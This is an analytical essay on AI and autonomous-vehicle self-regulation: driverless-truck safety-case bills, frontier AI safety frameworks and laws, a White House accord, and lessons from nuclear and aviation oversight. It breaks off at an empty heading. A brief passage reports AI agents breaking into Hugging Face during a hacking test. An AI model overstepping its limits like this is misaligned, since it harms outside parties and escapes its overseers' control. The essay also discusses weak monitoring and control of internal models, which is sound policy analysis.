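Two bills in Congress would require manufacturers to prove their systems safe through a safety case, as British offshore operators have had to do since Piper Alpha. The BUILD America 250 Act, a highway bill, would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard for driverless trucks. Manufacturers would have to show that a truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The safety case would cover the hardware and software, the conditions the truck can handle, a hazard analysis and a cybersecurity plan (FreightWaves, *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*). Manufacturers would then certify their own compliance.

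This extends self-certification to claims that are much harder to check. A regulator can repeat a braking test, but no quick test can settle whether a safety case is right. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident of matching that rate from road experience alone, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death, and it might have to start again after a major software change. It will therefore also rely on simulations, less serious crashes and assumptions about how they relate to deaths, which its own engineers will know best. FreightWaves' *Congress Wants to Put Driverless 80,000-Pound Trucks on the Road* (2026) reports that the main trade association for small trucking businesses opposed a similar bill because it lacked independent verification.

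That bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, covers cars as well as trucks. It would require a self-certified safety case and raise the limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000, according to Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026). FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) explains that a draft would also replace NHTSA's crash-reporting order with a national data repository, where trucking companies would report mileage as well as crashes. Reporting mileage would be a real gain, because ten crashes in one million miles is a rate 100 times higher than ten in 100 million.

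The bill would also override state laws on automated vehicles. Its supporters want to end conflicting state rules, which are an obstacle for trucks that cross several states. Depending on the final wording, though, the bill could remove the kind of permit that California used against Cruise. Unless NHTSA gained the power to stop a fleet as quickly, safety would depend more on the company's own safety case, which would also have lost an outside check.

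Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo and carmakers pushed for the act. Reason, a libertarian magazine, calls it a bill that incumbents wrote for themselves. The industry has not yet got what it wanted. A House subcommittee advanced the act 12 to 11 in February 2026, and its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted against it, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) reports that the highway bill passed its committee 62 to 2 in May but never reached a vote of the full House. Congress is likely to renegotiate it in 2027.

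On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The draft required a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said that the rules rely more on the maker's safety management system, its safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs. The phrase "competent and careful" leaves much for companies and officials to define, as does "appropriate" accuracy in the EU AI Act.

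The UN rules do require outside scrutiny of the company's claims. Manufacturers must have audited safety management systems that cover a driving system's whole life, and must show that their simulations are credible, UN News (2026) reports. In places that use type approval, including the European Union and Japan, a public authority must also approve a vehicle before sale. The United States does not use type approval. It belongs to a separate agreement with its own version of the rules, which each member must adopt through its own domestic procedure, according to Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore write nearly the same safety case for Germany and Texas. A German authority would have to accept it before the first sale, while under the American bills NHTSA might not examine it closely until after a crash.

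## Frontier AI developers as overseers of their own models

No American agency has a specific power to recall a general-purpose AI model, whereas a regulator can order a carmaker to recall a car even if the carmaker wrote its own safety case. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable of these models, therefore make many decisions that a public authority would make or review in aviation or nuclear power. They choose which dangers to test for, how much danger is too much, and when a model is ready for use.

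### What the developers decide

Most large developers have published a safety framework. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. All three follow a similar procedure. The company lists abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. For each, it sets a capability threshold, the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. If tests show that a new model has reached a threshold, the company adds protections, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model.

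Companies can use their judgement at each step to be stricter or more lenient. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. About a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for these safeguards so that they no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

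Developers also decide how to use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this use can be riskier than a public release. Employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. Developers have a strong commercial reason to give their best models this access, because a model that speeds up research helps build its successor.

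### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if their abilities outgrew its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

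Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that its tests often did not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security standards without government help. It had hoped its policy would encourage regulation, but the political climate in Washington had turned against new rules.

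Anthropic's new policy weakens the pledge to pause that the company made in 2023. A pause by one of several developers might do little to slow the others, but Anthropic already had well-funded rivals when it made the pledge, and such a pledge matters only when pausing would set the company back. The new policy also adds regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases, so outsiders can see more of the company's reasoning.

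Anthropic changed its own policy rather than a public rule, so the change was not regulatory capture. No outsider could have enforced the old pledge. The change matters beyond Anthropic because legislators had begun to base laws on frameworks that developers write and can revise.

### From company policy to law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets and assesses thresholds, what safeguards it uses and how it manages the risks of internal use. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about compliance.

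SB 53 makes a developer's promises enforceable but leaves much of their content to the developer. If one developer promises to have outside experts test every new model and another promises an internal review, only the first breaks the law by skipping the outside test. A developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to keep its promises vague. The developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge, and the law did not require Anthropic to keep it.

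The European Union gives its regulator more power. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. A company that signs the code writes a safety and security framework, defines levels of risk and states which level it will accept, much as the leading developers already did. The European Commission's AI Office can challenge the company's choices, and from August 2026 the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover under the act. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the act's duties apply to them too.

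In both places, company practice came before the legal standard, as it did with grievance procedures in American employment law. By itself, this is weak evidence of capture. The developers' frameworks were the most detailed texts available, and independent experts chaired the drafting of the European code. Officials might have written something similar without pressure from industry.

### What the rules miss about internal use

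Product safety laws usually apply when a company puts a product on the market. Kwon and Casper find that AI rules have inherited this approach, which leaves three gaps. It is often unclear whether a rule covers a model that only employees use. Companies may change an internal model continuously, while the rules require checks at fixed points. Regulators also have no independent way to find out which internal models exist.

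The table summarises their comparison of three laws and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026.

| Law or bill | Does it cover internal use? | What the authorities learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but it leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined | Quarterly risk summaries, and incidents within 15 days | The test data behind the summaries |
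| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined terms | Quarterly risk summaries, and incidents within 72 hours | The test data, and warnings from staff, who have no whistleblower protection under the act |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, if a company puts a system into service for its own use, but not if the system is solely for scientific research | The company's general safety framework and serious incidents | The detailed report on a model, which is due only when the model goes on the market |
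| Federal bill | Not in a way the government can enforce before outside release | Code, data and the model itself, on request | Any internal model that officials do not already suspect |

Suppose a California developer finishes a model in January, uses it to write code and run experiments, and releases it in July. The state would receive two quarterly summaries before the release, both written by the developer. If the developer retrained the model in February and gave it access to more systems in March, officials might not learn of either change in time to ask about it. This case fits well with McCarty's model of an agency that learns only by watching the firm regulate itself, except that the state would see even less than the agency in the model does.

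In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face gave the first public warning when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI took another four days to find that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site. A resident inspector at an AI developer would see far more than a quarterly summary shows, but would have to decide what to look at, because an internal system may consist of several models that call on one another and change every day. Requiring the company to reassess the system after every change would be unworkable, while requiring it only after "material" changes, as the European code does, lets the company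 decide which changes are material.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

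The accord has four layers of control. According to the National Law Review, it creates no penalty for breaking the commitments, assigns no agency to supervise them and names no auditor. The table lists each layer and what the text leaves open. It also gives the dates the White House announced after officials met the companies on 3 December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

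| Layer | What the company promises | What the accord leaves open | Date announced in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking other systems | Which tests to use, and what result is acceptable | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
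| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | How independent the team is from managers who want to release the model | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess the controls | The auditor's qualifications, independence and methods, and whether anyone publishes the results | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
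| Independent board committee | To receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | What the committee must do about a serious finding | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Companies in many other industries already use the same sequence of internal controls, internal checks, outside audit and board oversight. This approach could also last longer than detailed technical rules, which new models might soon make obsolete. But the usefulness of the outside audit depends on what the company asks the auditor to check. A company could ask an auditor to confirm that its monitoring software runs as described, and the auditor could truthfully say yes even if the software is designed to detect the wrong things.

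*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) describes the accord as closely resembling the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from many of the same companies in July 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those commitments and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew they would not be enough and followed them with an executive order. That order imposed some binding duties, so the 2023 pledges did not prevent regulation. Trump later revoked the order.

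Sanger argues that it is hard to find another industry that the government trusts to regulate itself despite such potential for harm, and writes that Boeing cannot certify its own planes as ready to fly. The comparison is too simple, since Boeing again issues some of its own airworthiness certificates. The better contrast is that the FAA can take this authority back, whereas no agency grants AI developers permission that it could later withdraw.

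### Criticism and defence of the accord

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, is one of the accord's main critics. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Earlier in the year, in a commentary on the administration's national AI framework, he asked whether democratic institutions or the companies that hold power over AI would write its rules. His employer, the Brookings Institution, disclosed in that commentary that Google and Meta are among its donors, so his criticism runs against the apparent interests of two of its funders.

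Wheeler's objection leaves room for company expertise. When AI executives at the G7 summit in June proposed a common process for setting standards, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer if governments and civil society took part and the results were enforceable. The accord satisfies neither condition, since the companies agreed to meet among themselves to establish standards and best practices.

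The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a post in which Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" and said that several layers of audits and reviews should give people more confidence in the technology. The signatories wrote that they were committed to the controls whether or not any law required them. The strongest argument for the controls is speed. By early December, the six companies had agreed to hire external auditors before the end of the year, while Congress had passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI after years of debate.

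Some outside commentators fall between these positions. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the framework a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance services, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

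The accord's most consequential sentence may be "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." If Congress did this and added penalties and standards for auditors, the accord would have led to regulation instead of preventing it. But companies would have written their own legal duties if Congress adopted the text unchanged. By early December 2026, the White House had announced deadlines for the companies but no plan to make any of them binding.

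### Has industry obtained weak rules, or none?

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in early 2024, before most of the rules in this section existed. The experts worried mainly that industry would obtain weak regulation or none, though most thought it had not yet captured American policy. The channel of influence they named most often, in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, which means steering which problems officials think about and how they frame them. Advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research came up in 10.

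On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days, and the signed order allows 30.

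This meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test, because people in industry deliberately sought a shorter period and got one. It is less clear that the change harmed the public. The trusted partners include organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and a longer wait would have delayed their chance to find and fix weaknesses. The analysis also does not show that industry pressure caused the change. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the final order, but so did Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, who also had criticisms.

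California provides stronger evidence of a retreat. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to undergo annual outside audits, and would have let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, relies mainly on disclosure and has no audit requirement. Policy therefore moved towards what most large developers had campaigned for. But some academics and members of Congress had also opposed SB 1047, and Newsom argued that it regulated models by their size instead of by the danger of their use. Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits, after amendments, probably outweighed its costs.

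Lobbying by AI developers has grown quickly. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, reported about $24 million for 2024. The totals do not show what a company asked for or whether it succeeded. People and companies in the industry have also funded opposing sides of the debate over regulation. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes much state regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

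Companies might also influence officials by flooding them with technical evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this on 2,664 public comments submitted in 40 federal proceedings on AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, checked its accuracy against comments they had annotated by hand, and compared groups while holding comment length constant. Universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as individual businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses.

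Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for information capture. In their data, trade associations, which usually represent industry, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, which suggests a division of labour. However, citation counts cannot measure influence, because an official may give more weight to one unsupported sentence from the company that built a model than to 20 academic references. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, congressional testimony and the media, none of which the study examined.

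The content of technical claims may matter more than their number. Yew and Judge (2025), cited by Tran and colleagues, argue that such claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. The accord fits that description in form. It treats safety as something companies achieve through monitoring and alignment (trying to make a model behave as its developers intend), and the companies themselves will set the standards for both.

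But the accord is poor evidence that industry talked the government out of stricter rules. *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical essay from 2026, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had called for binding federal oversight in the weeks before the meeting, and that the accord is weaker than what the signatories had publicly demanded. The administration had its own reasons to prefer a voluntary agreement. It had repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Carrigan found a similar political preference for light regulation in offshore drilling. The companies may have asked for less in private than in public, but a critic would need records of the private conversations to show it.

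### Do large developers want strict rules to keep rivals out?

According to Baker Botts, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that create an anti-competitive "moat". His warning applies Stigler's theory of regulatory capture to AI.

Whether a rule keeps rivals out depends largely on how its cost varies with company size. Suppose the accord's four layers became compulsory and cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion and 20% for one with $100 million. If the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, as SB 53 does for its main duties, no covered company would pay more than about 4%. The exemption would protect the start-ups that the moat argument is usually about, though larger companies would still have an advantage.

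The developers' record only partly supports the accusation. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate committee that the government license the most capable models, which could have kept newcomers out. In May 2025, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed SB 1047, although its compulsory audits would have given them some of the protection that Ferguson describes. Companies that mainly wanted protection from competitors would have been less likely to oppose the bill.

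*Incumbent Advantage* makes the subtler claim that the companies are using the accord to write the future law. It argues that all six signatories already operate the four layers and could comply on the first day, while other developers would have to build the structures from nothing. The claim that the signatories already have these layers fits poorly with the December dates, since the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. Some of them may have been formalising what they had, but if every signatory already had all four layers, it is odd that the White House needed to set deadlines.

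Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be a more serious problem. A developer cannot monitor such a model on a stranger's computer, so a law that copied the accord's duty to monitor models "during training and deployment" could be much harder for open-weight developers to comply with. This would help companies that keep their models on their own servers. However, Meta and Nvidia, which have both released open-weight models, signed the accord. They would have had little reason to support a requirement that would also hinder their own products, unless they expected the final law to exempt them.

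Ferguson's moat argument is also convenient for an administration that already opposes new AI laws, though he could still be right about the companies' motives. But his FTC is investigating several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over possibly unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel documents and testimony from executives. Ferguson is also vice-chair of the federal task force on "super intelligence", which is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. The task force also oversees the accord's implementation, so Ferguson, who distrusts the companies' reasons for wanting regulation, will help judge how well they regulate themselves.

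The two accusations are compatible if different companies want different things, or if the same company wants light rules for itself and heavy ones for its rivals. A law could also be both too weak and too burdensome. For example, it could require every developer to have a board committee, an internal team and an annual audit, but let each developer decide what the auditor examines. A small company would have to pay for all three, while a large one could comply without making its models any safer. If the companies publish the signatories' minimum standards, due by 31 January 2027, they will give some indication of whether the accord is developing the same problem.

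## When internal governance and public regulation support each other

The controls that six AI companies promised the White House resemble an arrangement that American nuclear operators created after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The operators let an industry body inspect their plants and report the results to their chief executives. They also knew that a federal agency could shut their plants down. Over the following decades the plants became much more reliable, and the arrangement is now probably the best-known example of an industry governing itself well.

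### The case for self-governance

A company's own staff usually see a fault first, and they can fix it without waiting for a new rule. An industry can also aim higher than the law, which generally sets a minimum that every competent firm can meet. Kidd (2022), in *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections*, adds that industry bodies have stronger incentives to change their rules as conditions change. Kidd, a law professor sceptical of most regulation, thinks self-regulation slightly reduces the regulator's lack of knowledge. But he thinks an industry that regulates itself is far more likely to protect established firms from competition.

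The US Navy shows how well internal governance can work. Between 1915 and 1963, it lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy created a safety system called SUBSAFE. Managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third office enforces the rules. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, the oil spill commission's report. However, the Navy loses its own crew and ship when a submarine sinks, and it has no competitors to undercut it, whereas a company may have to pay for safety that mostly benefits other people.

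### How a threat makes cooperation work

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explained how public regulation can supply the missing motive. They drew a regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base and increasingly severe sanctions above it. An inspector who finds a fault first tries to persuade the company to fix it. If the company refuses, the regulator sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Most cases should end at the base, where the pyramid is widest.

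A company that considers only its own costs will fix a fault when

c < q × S,

where c is the cost of the repair, S is what the company would lose from the heaviest sanction, and q is the chance that the regulator will eventually impose it. Suppose the repair costs $5 million. If the heaviest sanction is a $1 million fine, the company saves money by refusing, even if it is certain to pay the fine. If the regulator can close a plant at a cost to the company of $500 million, any chance above 1% is enough. Cruise, for example, could absorb its fines but not the loss of its California permit.

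Intermediate sanctions matter too. If a regulator can only impose a small fine or close the power station, the company may bet that no official would close it over one faulty valve. Gradually heavier sanctions make the threat more believable, because each one is proportionate to the company's last refusal to comply.

Ayres and Braithwaite thought only some companies calculate like this. Many managers want to obey the law, and an inspector who treats them as criminals may destroy their goodwill. Starting with persuasion preserves that goodwill, while the heavier sanctions deal with companies that would exploit a friendly regulator.

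They also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes rules to suit its own operations and the regulator approves them or sends them back. The company's compliance staff then enforce the rules, and must tell the regulator if managers overrule them. The state can punish a company for breaking its own rules. California's SB 53 includes only part of this, because no official can reject an AI developer's safety framework for being too weak.

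### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In 1979, the presidential commission on Three Mile Island called for strict federal standards and told the industry to also set and police its own standards of excellence. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it continuously, according to INPO's account in the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*. It now has 22 members.

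*Changing Business as Usual* describes how the inspections worked in 2011. A team of about 20 visited each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other operators for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where it watched staff handle simulated emergencies. It avoided checklists, which could encourage the staff to tick boxes.

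INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. At a private meeting once a year, its president told the chief executives every site's grade. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15% received a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a site with a 4 had to explain the result at the meeting. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Plants with top grades also get cheaper damage insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the operators own jointly. INPO membership is formally voluntary, but NEIL's board would quickly discuss cancelling the cover of any company that left.

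INPO can hire good inspectors because it matches industry salaries, and its members funded its $99 million budget in 2010. Unlike the American Petroleum Institute, INPO does not lobby for its industry.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks whether plants obey federal rules, while INPO compares them with a standard that is often higher. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly, but if it learns of a violation that the operator has not reported, it must make sure the NRC finds out. When a member ignores its findings, INPO can appeal to the chief executive, then to the board of directors, and finally suspend the company's membership. The NRC has the stronger power to close the plant.

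In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees gave the first in-depth account of this system and judged it a surprising success. The title refers to the operators' belief that a serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

### One success and one failure

In December 1984, INPO inspectors began to report serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO arranged more inspections, held meetings with the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and sent it increasingly detailed letters. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. A panel convened by INPO then condemned Philadelphia Electric's plan for reopening the plant, and several of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

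The oil spill commission credits INPO with prompting the shutdown and believes the case taught the industry to take INPO seriously. But INPO had pressed Philadelphia Electric for more than two years without success. The executives lost their positions only after the plant had closed and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart it. INPO contributed a frank judgement of the company's managers, which an agency that mainly checks compliance with rules would have found harder to make.

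Both bodies failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 17 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick contained the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had developed over several years, and INPO's regular inspections had not stopped it.

The NRC had come close to finding the damage at Davis-Besse. Similar reactors had developed cracks in the same area, so in late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced the decision, but the agency's chairman disputed that conclusion. FirstEnergy admitted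 in 2006 that its employees had given the NRC false information. Having two inspectorates offers less protection than it appears to if both rely on information from the same plant.

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, quotes an NRC commissioner who in 1985 accused his colleagues of "open hostility to the regulatory mission of this agency". If he was right, INPO made some of its early progress while its regulator was reluctant to act. Peach Bottom suggests that the NRC's legal power could still help INPO, even if the agency was slow to use it.

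### What the performance figures show

By 2011, American nuclear plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s and one-sixth the rate of radiation accidents. At the end of 2024, the median plant was available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output. INPO admits that progress has not been steady. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and INPO is struggling to halve the number of serious events from the 2021 level.

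These figures cannot isolate INPO's effect because every American operator joined, leaving no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and many states later opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave plant owners a stronger reason to avoid shutdowns. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that market competition and the consolidation of ownership were associated with about 10% better operating performance. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites a 1998 modelling study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns to INPO's work, but a model cannot fully replace a comparison with plants outside the system. Even an INPO executive gives the operators' own teams most of the credit, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s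 strategy for industry growth* (2026).

The absence of another meltdown since Three Mile Island is weaker evidence that INPO improved safety than it seems. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before the accident, and have run for about 4,500 since. If the risk had never changed, a single meltdown would have had about a 10% chance of falling in the earlier period. The comparison is also biased in INPO's favour, because the industry founded INPO in response to the accident, so the accident was certain to fall in the period before it.

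The number of emergency shutdowns and a plant's output are also poor guides to the risk of rare disasters, just as injury rates were at BP. The NRC considered Davis-Besse a good performer while acid was eating through its reactor lid.

### Voluntary incident reporting in aviation

Inspectors visit a nuclear plant every two years, but in aviation, pilots and mechanics see problems every day. In 1974, a TWA aircraft hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

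The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began soon afterwards, is meant to share such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report near misses, confusing procedures and their own mistakes. They send the reports to NASA instead of the FAA, because NASA cannot punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports with the FAA and publishes them in a database. It does not remove these details from reports of crimes or accidents.

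Someone who accidentally breaks an aviation rule and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or licence suspension, provided they have not broken the rules in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation if it finds out from another source. Many airlines also run their own reporting programmes, in which a committee with one representative each from the airline, the union and the FAA decides how to respond to each report. The FAA's representative therefore sees cases that the agency might otherwise never discover.

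*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists aviation safety reporting among several existing models for monitoring AI systems in use. Aviation reporting's offer of protection from penalties is valuable only because the FAA can punish people who break its rules. AI engineers have less to gain from a similar scheme, since few laws impose penalties on them that a regulator could waive. An AI scheme would probably have to attract reports another way, such as by protecting employees from employer retaliation.

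Reporting also does not ensure that anyone acts. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, American pilots used the system to complain about the Boeing 737 MAX, and one called its flight manual "criminally insufficient". The FAA let the aircraft keep flying until March 2019, after a second crash. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't report it.

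### When companies keep their commitments

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when a promise to self-regulate changes what a company does. The study covers American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when the facilities had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

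The result on threats can be reconciled with Ayres and Braithwaite, because heavy surveillance is a kind of background threat. A manager who volunteers a commitment while inspectors visit regularly may come to see it as the company's own policy, while one who signs to escape a fine may lose interest once the threat of a fine has passed. However, the companies chose whether to commit, so those that signed under threat may already have been less willing to change.

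Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement. One failure described in *Changing Business as Usual* supports this conclusion. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to prepare for a sharp fall in house prices.

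The other failure involved coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations. Political opposition blocked regulation, and the Environmental Protection Agency let electric utilities follow a voluntary plan instead. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also runs nuclear plants and is a member of INPO. The authority had experience of rigorous self-regulation, but its coal operations had no equivalent of INPO and the NRC to enforce it.

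Self-governance therefore seems most likely to work when a small group of companies can compare one another's performance, expert inspectors can examine each company's internal operations, and every member expects to suffer if another fails. A public authority also has to monitor the companies independently and be able to stop one that refuses to improve.

The nuclear industry may soon test that last requirement. According to Camacho, the NRC plans fewer inspections, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. He also calls INPO's assessments "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If he is right, the cuts might do little harm at first. But Short and Toffel's findings suggest that companies may keep their commitments less well when officials watch them less.

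Only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The established operators joined INPO after an accident frightened them, but many of these start-ups have never run a reactor, so they would pay for INPO's inspections before seeing any benefit.

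### A self-regulatory organisation for AI

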